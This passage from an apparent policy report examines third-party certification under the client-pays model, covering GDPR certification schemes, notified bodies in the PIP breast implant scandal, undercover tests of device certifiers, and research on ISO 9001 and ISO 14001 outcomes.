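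Certified companies remain fully responsible for complying with the GDPR, and authorities can still investigate and fine them. In its brochure *GDPR certification*, Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) describes a certificate as possible proof of good faith. It may reduce a penalty if the company can show concretely what protective measures it took, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will avoid one.

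Most of TRUSTe's weaknesses have a counterpart in these rules.

| Weakness at TRUSTe | GDPR rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It wrote its own undemanding criteria | A public authority must approve the criteria | The criteria follow data protection law, which may not cover everything users care about |
| It needed no licence to sell its web seal | Certifiers need accreditation | The accreditor sees only part of a certifier's work |
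| It relied mainly on applicants' own answers | Applicants must give the certifier access | An auditor may not look closely |
| It skipped annual reviews | Certificates expire after three years at most | A certifier may skip checks in between |
| It rarely revoked a certificate | The certifier or the authority must withdraw a certificate when the holder stops complying | Neither may notice |

Authorities can also fine certifiers that breach their duties. Article 83 sets the maximum at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than TRUSTe paid.

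The client still chooses and pays the certifier, and CNPD takes no part in setting the price. A certifier may also sell several services to one client. Grant Thornton Luxembourg's *GDPR-CARPA certification*, for example, offers to benchmark a company against the criteria as well as to certify it. The rules also don't fully prevent certificate shopping. Article 43 requires certifiers to tell the authority why they granted or withdrew a certificate, but it doesn't mention refusals, so a company might fail with one certifier and quietly try another.

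### Eight years of uptake

Luxembourg moved first, but its data protection authority, CNPD, still took about four years to adopt a certification scheme. CNPD wrote the scheme, GDPR-CARPA, itself and consulted the public in June 2018 and May 2021 before adopting it in May 2022 (CNPD, *The certification scheme "GDPR CARPA"*). In October 2022, it became the first authority in Europe to accredit a GDPR certifier, EY PFS Solutions (Delev, 2022, *Luxembourg delivers first GDPR accreditation*).

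GDPR-CARPA has unusually strong safeguards against skipped reviews. A certified organisation must pass a full audit every year, and the auditor takes formal responsibility for an opinion on whether the organisation's controls worked over a period of time, not just whether they existed on paper. But the scheme is open only to organisations established in Luxembourg, and it excludes data processing aimed specifically at children under 16. It also does not certify security, for which CNPD recommends other certificates.

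Europrivacy, owned by the European Centre for Certification and Privacy, became the first European Data Protection Seal in the same month as the first accreditation. EuroPriSe, a German scheme for processors, is approved both as a national scheme and as a European seal. Other schemes followed in Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and France. The EDPB's *Certification* page lists a December 2025 opinion on a Greek scheme, C.E.C.L. The scheme covers human resources, according to *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), a map by the French authority CNIL.

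The official register, EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 entries in both August and September 2026. Fourteen are sets of criteria, from ten scheme owners, and the other three are requirements for accrediting certifiers. Europrivacy has three of the fourteen, and EuroPriSe and the Dutch scheme Brand Compliance have two each, partly because the EDPB keeps older versions on the list. Several scheme owners are certification or accounting firms, such as TÜV NORD CERT and BDO Austria. If they also certify against their own criteria, they face the moral hazard that Cihon and colleagues saw in Denmark, although under the GDPR an authority has to approve the criteria.

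The register doesn't show how many certifiers are accredited. In Luxembourg, three companies were accredited for GDPR-CARPA and two for Europrivacy by February 2026 (CNPD, 2026). EY PFS Solutions has held both accreditations. CNIL's *List of approved certification mechanisms* (2026) records that nobody could apply for France's national Lexing certificate in January 2026 because no certifier was accredited for it.

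No official register gives the total number of certificates issued. Article 42 requires the EDPB to publish a list of schemes, but not of the companies they certify. Europrivacy has its own registry, and a certificate becomes valid only once it appears there. But in November 2024 the registry page showed results only after a visitor typed at least three characters into the search, and it gave no overall total. A bank can therefore check Tessel's certificate, but a researcher would find it hard to compare all the holders with similar companies. Edelman could test TRUSTe because TRUSTe published a list of its members. There is no comparable evidence on whether GDPR certificates provide real assurance.

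### Certificates for companies outside Europe

In April 2026 the EDPB widened the market with two opinions on Europrivacy, announced in its *118th Plenary meeting* (2026). The first opened the scheme to companies outside Europe that are subject to the GDPR because they offer goods or services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour. The second made a version of Europrivacy the first European seal that companies can use as a safeguard for transferring data out of Europe. CNPD's *International data transfers* (2026) describes the decisions as a step towards greater transparency and stronger safeguards.

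The transfer certificate is for recipients that aren't subject to the GDPR, so the scheme relies on a contract to bind them. Under the terms described in PPC Land's *Europrivacy gets EU seal of approval as a data transfer tool* (2026), the recipient must accept audits by European authorities, let the people whose data it holds enforce the rules against it, and return or delete the data if it loses the certificate. It must also assess whether its country's laws would prevent it from complying, and if they would, the application stops. Joint controllers, which decide together how to use data, can't use the scheme.

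Transfers can't begin until the recipient is certified, so an auditor may have to test some safeguards with fake data and recheck them at the next surveillance audit. Until then, the certificate partly relies on a prediction that those safeguards will work on real data. Skipping a surveillance audit would therefore do more damage than it did at TRUSTe, because nobody would have checked that prediction.

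The EDPB's factsheet *GDPR certification* (2026), published in August to encourage companies to apply, describes certificates as "reliable and independently verified assurance" and lists benefits such as customers' trust, easier compliance and evidence of due diligence after a data breach. It has no figures on whether certified companies have fewer breaches or complaints, and it leaves prices to the certifiers. Europrivacy's press release *Major Change in International Data Transfers* (2026) credits the scheme with lower compliance costs and new revenue, based on reports from early adopters, who are unlikely to be a representative sample.

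### Why uptake was slow

Businesses told the European Commission that certification isn't widely used because developing a scheme is slow and complex, according to *Annexes to COM(2024)357* (2024), part of the Commission's second report on the GDPR. This explains the low use before 2022 well, since there were no accredited certifiers for companies to go to.

It explains the later years less well. Europrivacy won approval as a European seal in October 2022, but CNPD, the authority that had put it forward, accredited its first Europrivacy certifier only in October 2025. France approved Lexing's criteria in July 2025, three months after the EDPB's opinion, and six months later there was still no certifier. By 2026 the EDPB could also act quickly, approving the Europrivacy transfer certificate 76 days after it received the application on 29 January. Some of the delay evidently comes after approval.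 Accreditation may be slow, or certifiers may not apply because they see too few potential clients.

A weak legal reward would help explain a lack of clients. Suppose Tessel has a 1% chance each year of a €1 million fine, and a certificate would reduce the fine by a fifth. The certificate would save it an average of €2,000 a year, and even that depends on an authority's discretion. Most of the certificate's value would have to come from customers. The transfer certificate also gives holders a legal basis for receiving data, so its sales are a partial test of this explanation. If it sells much better than the ordinary certificate, the weak reward was probably a large part of the problem. Poor sales would be harder to interpret, since companies can already transfer data under the Commission's standard contract clauses without hiring a certifier.

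There is little evidence on what certification costs. The EDPB and CNPD both say the price depends on the organisation's size, the complexity of its data processing and the certificate's scope, but neither publishes typical amounts. GDPR-CARPA's full yearly audits almost certainly cost more than lighter surveillance visits. A company with many uses of data may have to pay for several certificates, or certify only the use its customers ask about.

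Cheaper substitutes could also have reduced demand for GDPR certificates. TechGDPR's *GDPR certification*, a consultancy's guide, warns companies not to confuse certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, with certificates under Article 42. A customer that wants general reassurance may not care about the difference, particularly if its suppliers already have the ISO certificate. This explanation is plausible, but showing that ISO certificates displaced GDPR ones would require evidence of what customers accept.

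*Data Protection Certification Mechanisms*, a study for the Commission, listed endorsement by authorities among the factors behind uptake, along with economic considerations, quality and reputation. GDPR schemes have as much official endorsement as a private certificate can have, so endorsement evidently isn't enough to ensure uptake. Most likely, slow approval held the market back until 2022, and weak demand and slow accreditation have mattered more since.

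### Strict criteria, untested auditors

The GDPR requires authorities to encourage certification, as the EDPB (2025) noted in an opinion on a German scheme from the TÜV group. But the board required 26 changes to the scheme, according to PPC Land's *European board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification*. Some of the faults were basic, such as a criterion that referred to another that no longer existed, which could have left auditors unable to assess it properly. Without the review, certifiers would have applied these flawed criteria to paying clients.

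Strict approval therefore probably prevented scheme owners from competing by offering easier criteria. It does much less to stop certifiers from competing by offering easier audits against the same criteria. Accreditation and the threat of fines are meant to deter that, but they have hardly been tested in the market. TRUSTe had well over a thousand members and took several years to decline, and nobody knows whether the GDPR schemes have certified even a tenth as many companies.

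The supervisors also have an interest in the market's success. CNPD owns GDPR-CARPA, accredits its certifiers and enforces the law against the companies they certify. Two CNPD officials contributed to an article in the Luxembourg publication Delano in which Grant Thornton, one of those certifiers, described the risks of not getting certified. A regulator that has promoted a certificate will find it more awkward to expose a bad one, though none of this is evidence of lax supervision. Publishing the names of all certificate holders would let outsiders check them, as Edelman did with TRUSTe.

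## Notified bodies for medical devices

A manufacturer can't legally sell breast implants in the European Union without a certificate, whereas Tessel can sell its loan program to a bank without a GDPR certificate. The implant manufacturer also chooses and pays the certifier that decides whether to grant it. Medical devices therefore show how the client-pays model works when the law guarantees demand for certificates and certifying an unsafe product can injure people.

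### One certificate for every country

EU product-safety laws set essential requirements, for example that a device must not endanger patients when doctors use it as intended. Technical standards supply the detail. The manufacturer declares that its product meets the requirements and puts the CE marking on it, which lets it sell the product in every member state. For simple devices such as bandages, this declaration is usually enough. For riskier devices, the manufacturer also needs a certificate from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated and notified to the European Commission. Tessel would generally need such a certificate if it started making software that reads X-rays. The EU has since extended the system to some other AI products.

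Under the 1993 directive that long governed medical devices, a manufacturer could apply to any notified body designated for the task, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Europe had over 70 of these bodies and more than 500,000 devices on the market in 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). Because one certificate gave access to the whole market, patients' safety depended less on the average body than on the most lenient one, which could approve a dangerous implant that every other body would have rejected.

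National authorities were supposed to keep lenient bodies out, but they had weak reasons to be strict. Suppose a country has 2% of the EU's patients. If its authority designates a careless notified body whose clients sell throughout the EU, about 98% of the injured patients will live elsewhere, while the body's jobs and taxes stay at home. The United States avoids this problem because a single public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether companies can market a device. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012), published in the medical journal BMJ, drew this contrast between the two systems.

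### What TÜV Rheinland agreed to check

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant maker in the south of France, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, TÜV first approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants, in October 1997. When breast implants moved into the highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine the design of PIP's silicone implants. It approved the design in March 2004, based on a dossier that named a particular brand of gel.

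According to the criminal investigation, PIP had been using a different, industrial gel since October 2002. TÜV checked the design on paper and visited the factory to see whether PIP was following its procedures. TÜV's job didn't include testing finished implants.

According to the Court of Justice, TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV counted thirteen audits, on average 11.5 months apart, which would cover a slightly longer period. It carried out none in 2005. During audits, PIP hid the unapproved gel and gave the auditors batch records and manufacturing instructions describing the approved one. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) calls the fraud "particularly sophisticated" and notes that the criminal courts counted TÜV among its victims. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to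 four years in prison.

France's medicines agency inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. TÜV suspended PIP's certificates later that month, seven and a half years after the fraud began. The implants tended to rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry recommended that women have them removed as a precaution.

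Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received PIP implants, including 47,000 in the United Kingdom, according to estimates in *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*, from Crown Office Chambers, a set of London barristers. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that a lawyer for a victims' association also cited 400,000 victims worldwide. Fewer women will have received the industrial gel, because PIP used it in only part of its production.

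### The missing gel

The best evidence against TÜV comes from PIP's purchases. From 2002, PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was making, and in 2004 it bought none. TÜV's auditors had access to the accounts and used order forms to check raw materials. They spent three days at PIP in November 2004 and found serious faults in sterilisation and complaint handling, but didn't act on the missing gel purchases.

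Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports that PIP sold about a million of the implants between 2001 and 2010, or roughly 100,000 a year. TÜV argued that even at that volume, a year without any purchases of the approved filling was hard to spot, because PIP bought seven other silicone gels from the same supplier. To find the gap, an auditor would have had to pick out one gel, work out how much of it that year's implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that such a check was justified only if there was already a reason to suspect the gel. It also said, citing an official French report, that PIP's rupture rate stayed around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and that the authorities saw an increase only at the end of 2009.

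The defence is partly convincing, since injury statistics gave TÜV no warning for years. But the Paris appeal court found that the auditors didn't have the design dossier, which specified the approved gel. Having it would have made the check easier, though TÜV said they didn't need it to audit a quality system. The people who examined the design knew which gel PIP should be buying, and those who examined its orders could see what it bought, but nobody compared the two. More diligent auditors could have made the comparison without any change in who paid them.

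### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's federal court asked the Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

In its 2017 judgment, the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they did have "a duty to be alert", and if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could stand. The court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. The trade publication Medtech Insight wrote in *EU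 Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* that the judgment raised more questions than it answered.

Courts in different countries then reached opposite results. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that more than 240 German decisions favoured TÜV, that the last German claim failed in 2023, and that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims. Part of the disagreement was about facts. The German court that referred Schmitt's case had understood that TÜV never inspected PIP's business records, and the lower appeal court had seen no grounds for suspicion. The French courts found that the auditors had used PIP's order forms and that the forms were grounds for suspicion.

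The French litigation changed direction several times:

- **2013:** A commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 women, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*.
- **2015:** The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV, which had already paid out €5.8 million, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.
- **2018:** The Cour de cassation annulled that decision and sent the case to Paris.
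- **February 2021:** In a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. More than 13,000 women were to get €3,000 each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).
- **May 2021:** The Paris appeal court held TÜV liable too, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.
- **May 2023:** The Cour de cassation confirmed the main finding of negligence. It rejected the 2006 starting date in one distributor's claim, because the purchases had been suspicious earlier, and sent that question to an appeal court in Lyon.
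- **January 2024:** A French court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, according to Implant-Register.

The Cour de cassation ruled on certifier liability again on 31 January and 5 June 2024. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite both rulings for the principle that a certifier can be liable if the circumstances called for inspections that could have revealed the defect.

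Compensation came too late to be much of a deterrent. The February 2021 award was worth about €39 million. In 2002, a certifier with the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier would have valued that payment at roughly €5 million, even if it had been certain of having to pay. Strausz's model assumes quick discovery, but discovery at PIP took more than seven years, and the first appeal ruling against the certifier took another eleven.

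### Was TÜV captured?

The French courts' findings fit several explanations, sometimes more than one at once.

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| PIP hid the industrial gel during audits and supplied false records | Deception by the manufacturer |
| The directive didn't generally require unannounced visits or tests of implants | A narrow mandate |
| Auditors saw the order forms and missed the shortage of approved gel | Incompetence, or leniency |
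| Auditors played down serious, recurring faults and recommended keeping the certificate | Leniency, or incompetence |
| TÜV's French subsidiary audited PIP and also managed the commercial relationship | An opportunity for capture |

The last finding comes closest to showing capture. Auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary carried out or joined all the audits. The Cour de cassation noted that this subsidiary had done business with PIP since 1997 and had grown steadily closer to it. The subsidiary handled PIP's commercial dealings with the German notified body and set the notified body's pay. According to TÜV's own summary of the Paris judgment, the appeal judges had pointed out that two auditors managed the finances of the certification, and that PIP got a 31% discount on a training course because a TÜV auditor attended it. TÜV answered that none of this showed a lack of independence and that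 most of it happened after 2006.

These facts show that TÜV was badly placed to judge PIP impartially, but not that it was stricter with clients it needed less, which would be better evidence of capture. The fee also wasn't necessary for PIP to escape detection. The French medicines agency, which PIP didn't pay, suspended PIP's implants in December 2000 because of missing documents, lifted the suspension within months, and then failed to discover the fraud for years. The FDA sent PIP a warning letter about its saline implants in 2000, but TÜV said it never knew about the letter.

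PIP's deception and TÜV's narrow mandate probably explain why the first audits missed the fraud, and negligence explains much of the later failure to detect it. Capture is plausible but unproven. An auditor paid by the government would also have missed the hidden gel on an announced visit, though she might have been less inclined to play down the faults she did find.

### A toxic hip and a fruit net

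PIP deceived its certifier, but in 2012 the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested how certifiers would respond to a manufacturer that admitted its device was dangerous. Undercover reporters invented an all-metal hip replacement, the Changi TMH, based on a product that its maker had recalled worldwide. Their dossier on the device reported tests in which it released potentially toxic levels of metal ions into the body. The reporters posed as a Chinese manufacturer, presented the hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations.

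Bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. Medical Xpress, which carried the BMJ's press release, lists other replies:

- An official at ITC, a Czech body, said it was on the side of manufacturers and their products, "not on the side of patients".
- EVPU, a Slovak body, was willing to "cross the line" and advise the applicant it would assess.
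- A Hungarian body said its clients rarely if ever failed.
- An employee of a Turkish body described certification as a "money making business".
- Only a few bodies said they would insist on a clinical study, and many couldn't explain what form one should take.

Notified bodies' quotations ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, and the bodies also competed on speed and on the chance of success they promised. Some relied on sales partners abroad. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, described a meeting in Seoul at which a company that called itself ITC's exclusive partner and claimed more than 1,000 clients offered to all but guarantee access to the European market. The same group of companies also sold consultancy through legally separate firms.

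Newcastle University reported that one Czech certifier's fee also depended on whether the hip implant passed. Bolton and colleagues instead recommend, based on their model, a fee that the client owes whatever the result. Under a success fee, the certifier loses money by refusing certification, even if the client never threatens to leave.

Defenders of the system could reply that the reporters mostly heard from salespeople. A provisional approval isn't a certificate, and a later technical review might have rejected the hip. A spokesman for SGS, another certifier, said that its own review would have caught the problem, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. ITC said it complied with the law. The published quotations also come from only some of the 14, so they don't show how often notified bodies passed dangerous devices. But a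 manufacturer shopping for a certificate would have talked to the same salespeople and learned which bodies to try first, and a few lenient ones were enough for that purpose.

A second test became famous in 2018 through the Implant Files, an investigation by more than 250 journalists in 36 countries. Jet Schouten, a Dutch television journalist, wrote an application that presented a supermarket net for mandarin oranges as a vaginal mesh, an implant that supports organs after a prolapse. The three notified bodies she approached indicated that the product could win approval. None issued a certificate, so the test has the same limitation as the fake hip. But it is more worrying in one way, because an examiner who had asked for a sample and looked into its origin could have discovered that it was fruit packaging.

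### Fewer certifiers and surprise visits

The directive had always allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, but when the European Commission recommended them in 2013, after the PIP scandal, it referred to "the absence of established practice for unannounced audits". The Commission called for one at least every third year, and more often for high-risk devices. It also told auditors to compare the quantities of crucial raw materials with the quantities of finished products, which would have exposed PIP.

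In the same year, the EU introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in inspecting their notified bodies. These experts had less reason to protect a local business, and patients in their own countries were at risk if the body was careless. Many bodies left the market or lost part of their designation.

The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, went further. Every notified body had to apply for designation again and pass a joint assessment. The regulation also changed the rules for bodies and their clients:

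- Notified bodies must make unannounced visits at least once every five years. This is less often than the Commission had recommended, but it is a legal duty.
- As a general rule, a lead auditor can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. It must also disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications.
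- Notified bodies must publish their standard fees.
- For certain high-risk implants, an independent panel of experts can review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

The disclosure rule directly addresses shopping among honest certifiers. A notified body that knows about two previous refusals can examine the device more closely, because a pass on the third attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first. But a manufacturer can still sound out several bodies before applying, as the undercover reporters did, and at that stage there are no refusals to disclose.

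The manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier. When the Commission first proposed the reform, Prescrire, an independent French medical journal, objected to this arrangement, arguing that conflicts of interest made notified bodies unfit to assess high-risk devices. The regulation kept the arrangement but made notified bodies harder to set up and easier to check.

There were more than 70 notified bodies in 2012. Only one had a designation under the new regulation in January 2019, and about 20 had one when the regulation took effect in May 2021. The number recovered to about 50 by 2025. Some of the decline occurred because British bodies lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU. The bodies also had more work, because the regulation demanded more clinical evidence for each device and required certificates for some products that hadn't needed them before.

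### From shopping to queues

Manufacturers that once compared certifiers' prices now struggled to find one that could take them on. In January 2023, the Commission reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation by October 2022 and had issued 1,990 certificates. Certification took 13 to 18 months on average. About 22,800 certificates from the old system were due to expire by May 2024, around 17,000 of them in the first five months of that year. At the current pace, notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by that deadline.

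The EU avoided a mass expiry of certificates by extending the deadlines in March 2023. Manufacturers that applied in time can use their old certificates until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. The shortage therefore weakened the reform. Hospitals can keep buying useful devices, but some of those devices will have been sold for years under certificates from the system that the fake hip discredited.

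Queues take away most of the force of a client's threat to leave, because other bodies are full and the certifier can replace the client from its waiting list. The client's future business is then worth little as a bribe, so the certifier can be strict at little risk. But Barnett's warning about monopolies also applies. A manufacturer that waited more than a year for its certificate won't readily switch to another body, so a certifier can become slow, expensive or careless without losing many clients. Carelessness is a likelier problem than leniency, because a manufacturer that can't leave has less power to demand lenient treatment.

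Notified bodies might take 18 months because they examine each device thoroughly, because they have too few staff, or because manufacturers send incomplete files, so the queue isn't evidence that assessments have improved. Repeating the fake-hip test under the new rules would help separate these explanations, especially if the testers pursued the application to a decision.

### The 2025 proposals

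In December 2025 the Commission proposed another revision of the regulation, this time to reduce costs and delays. Certificates would no longer expire after five years at most. Instead, notified bodies would review them periodically, depending on the risk. The proposal would also lower fees for small manufacturers and encourage "structured dialogue", in which a manufacturer and its notified body discuss the evidence before and during an assessment.

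Ending the five-year limit on certificates would free auditors for new applications, and the PIP case suggests that renewals protect less than they seem to. TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system in 2004 and 2007 and issued a second design certificate in 2009, while PIP was using industrial gel. Surprise visits and comparisons of purchases with output would have been more useful. The advantage of an expiry date is that a certificate lapses if the certifier does nothing, whereas periodic reviews can be skipped, as TRUSTe's were.

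Structured dialogue carries more risk. A manufacturer that learns early what evidence it needs will submit a better file, which should shorten the queue for everyone. But an assessor who has helped plan the evidence will find it harder to reject. Explaining a requirement can also turn into advising on how to meet it, which EVPU offered to do in 2012.

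## ISO certificates for quality, environment and information security

The law requires a hip implant to have a certificate, but most companies buy ISO certificates because customers ask for them. King, Lenox and Terlaak report in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (2005) that more than 600,000 companies worldwide were certified to a management standard. Because there are so many, researchers can compare them with uncertified companies, which nobody has been able to do for GDPR certificates.

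The most familiar standards are ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for the environment and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. All three are management-system standards, as is ISO/IEC 42001 for AI.

### What the auditor examines

| Standard | What the auditor looks for | What a certified company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Whether the company finds out what customers require, controls how it makes its products, checks them before release and deals with the causes of complaints | Make mediocre products very consistently |
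| ISO 14001 | Whether it knows its environmental impacts and legal duties, sets objectives, assigns responsibility and tracks progress | Pollute more than its competitors |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether it assesses the risks to its information, chooses security controls and justifies leaving out any on the standard's list | Suffer a breach through a risk that it had knowingly accepted |

A company can meet these standards with poor results because it sets most of the targets itself. Suppose Tessel has an ISO 9001 certificate and sets itself a limit of 5% of answers quoting the wrong interest rate. The auditor checks that Tessel measures its error rate and acts when it goes above 5%, so Tessel could keep its certificate while giving one borrower in twenty a wrong answer.

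ISO 14001 requires a commitment to obey environmental law and to keep improving. But *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) points out that a plant with a poor legal record can get a certificate, and can keep it without showing that its record has improved.

### Audit days and faults

A first audit has two stages. The auditor reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then visits to see whether people do what the documents describe. She might pick ten customer complaints and ask to see what happened to each.

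An audit's length depends mainly on the number of staff. For a company of about 100 people like Tessel, the usual starting point is 7 auditor-days for ISO 9001 and 12 for ISO/IEC 27001. The certifier can add days for complexity or remove up to 30% if it can justify the cut. Surveillance audits take about a third as long as the first audit.

These rules limit how far certifiers can compete by selling shorter audits, but a certifier can still find reasons to cut an audit from 7 days to 5, or send cheaper auditors. Headcount is also a poor guide to the harm a software company can do, since Tessel's 100 employees could be responsible for answers to millions of borrowers.

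If the company fails to meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the company's plan for correcting it. If the company hasn't fixed a major nonconformity within six months of the visit, the certifier has to repeat the second stage.

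A chemical spill or a data breach isn't automatically a nonconformity, though failing to investigate one would be. Auditors can also be lenient when they decide whether a nonconformity is major or minor. Grading a serious fault as minor spares the client a delay, and customers who see only the certificate can't tell that it happened. The French courts found that TÜV's auditors had played down serious faults at PIP.

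### Independence rules and certificates outside them

The ban on consultancy in NABCB's AI checklist comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Under the same standard, an auditor who has advised a client must wait two years before auditing it. During an audit, auditors may describe a fault but mustn't suggest its cause or solution. Someone who didn't take part in the audit must make the final decision on the certificate.

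The last rule protects against an auditor who has grown too close to a client, but the person who decides whether to certify works for the same certifier and depends on the same fee. The consultancy ban still lets companies hire an independent consultant to prepare them, and many do. A consultant whose reputation depends on clients passing has a reason to recommend a lenient certifier, so clients may end up with one without ever comparing certifiers.

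These rules bind only certifiers that want accreditation. A company can legally buy an ISO 9001 certificate from an unaccredited certifier, which can also sell the company the procedures it certifies. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), one of the two forums that Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced, described unaccredited certificates as "of questionable value" in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017). It also complained about companies that "certify" themselves.

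An unaccredited certifier may have done an honest audit, but a forged certificate is issued without one. Customers struggle to tell either from an accredited certificate unless they look up the certifier. Companies therefore benefit from buying cheap certificates when their customers don't check. The studies below mostly use lists of certified companies, so they provide little evidence of how common worthless certificates are.

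### Do certified companies do better?

Certified companies may do better because well-run companies are more likely to apply, which researchers call selection, or because certification improves the companies that get it, which they call treatment.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) tracked nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment and pay grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't.

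Matching removes differences that researchers can see, such as industry or size, but not the owner's private expectations. An owner who expects to close within two years is unlikely to start a certification project, so adopters would survive more often even if ISO 9001 did nothing. The faster growth is also ambiguous, because a label that only helped marketing would increase sales too. Levine and Toffel's results are reassuring for a bank that worries about its supplier going bankrupt, but they don't show that certified companies make better products.

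### ISO 14001 and pollution

Environmental certificates are easier to test because American regulators record which plants break clean-air rules. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 plants, of which 151 had an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each plant was out of compliance.

To account for selection, they first estimated how likely each plant was to get certified, based on its size, earlier violations, inspections, emissions and neighbourhood. They then compared compliance, adjusting for that likelihood and for the plant's record in 1995 and 1996. They concluded that certification reduced the share of time plants were out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

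The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range of about 4 to 52 days. It also depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of 4 days a year. Even those figures are doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all 3,709 plants, which can't be right if the 96% without certificates averaged 12.5%.

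The adjustments make the effect larger because, according to the model, plants that were more prone to violations were also more likely to seek certification. This resembles the adverse selection that Edelman found at TRUSTe, except that here the worse applicants seem to have improved. The model requires at least one factor that affects certification without directly affecting compliance, and Potoski and Prakash used emissions. They argued that clean-air rules mostly specify equipment and reporting rather than amounts of pollution. But inspectors may watch heavy polluters more closely and so find more violations. The result held when Potoski and Prakash dropped the assumption about emissions, though it then relied on a statistical assumption about unobserved differences between plants.

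Another weakness is that a plant certified late in 2001 counts as certified, although nearly all of its measured compliance came before the certificate. Preparing for the audit might have improved compliance, but so might whatever persuaded the plant's managers to apply.

In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied over 3,000 plants and found that those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their pollution emissions more than the others, after controlling for other differences. The "weak sword" is the standard's weak system for monitoring and punishing companies. If the result is right, even limited checking can change what some companies do.

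Other researchers found no such improvement. King and colleagues followed 7,899 American plants and compared each plant with its own earlier performance, which removes any advantage that a plant always had. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists King's study among those that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. A Swedish study, *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, compared 66 firms that had an environmental management system with 50 that didn't, over 12 years and on six kinds of environmental performance. It took account of improvements that firms had made before adopting the system, and found no statistically significant differences. With so few firms, though, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

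In *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) found that the standard's effect on pollution varied between countries and kinds of environmental impact, which could partly explain the conflicting results. They also warned that the usual statistical corrections for selection may not be enough, which is a problem for studies like Potoski and Prakash's. On balance, ISO 14001 has probably improved environmental performance at some plants, but the average effect is uncertain and could be close to zero.

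### Certified on paper

Some companies could have made real improvements even if the average is near zero. Aravind and Christmann (2011) tested this by separating certified facilities by how well they had implemented ISO 14001. Facilities with high-quality implementation performed better than comparable uncertified ones, but certified facilities as a whole did not, and neither did those with low-quality implementation. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), the low-quality group had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems.

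Both groups had the same certificate, so a customer couldn't tell them apart. This is what Cihon and colleagues call symbol-substance decoupling. Lenient or hurried auditing may also have played a part, since a careful auditor should notice a neglected system, but Aravind and Christmann's comparison doesn't show whether it did. The comparison also doesn't prove that good implementation caused the better results, because managers who take an environmental system seriously probably take pollution seriously in other ways.

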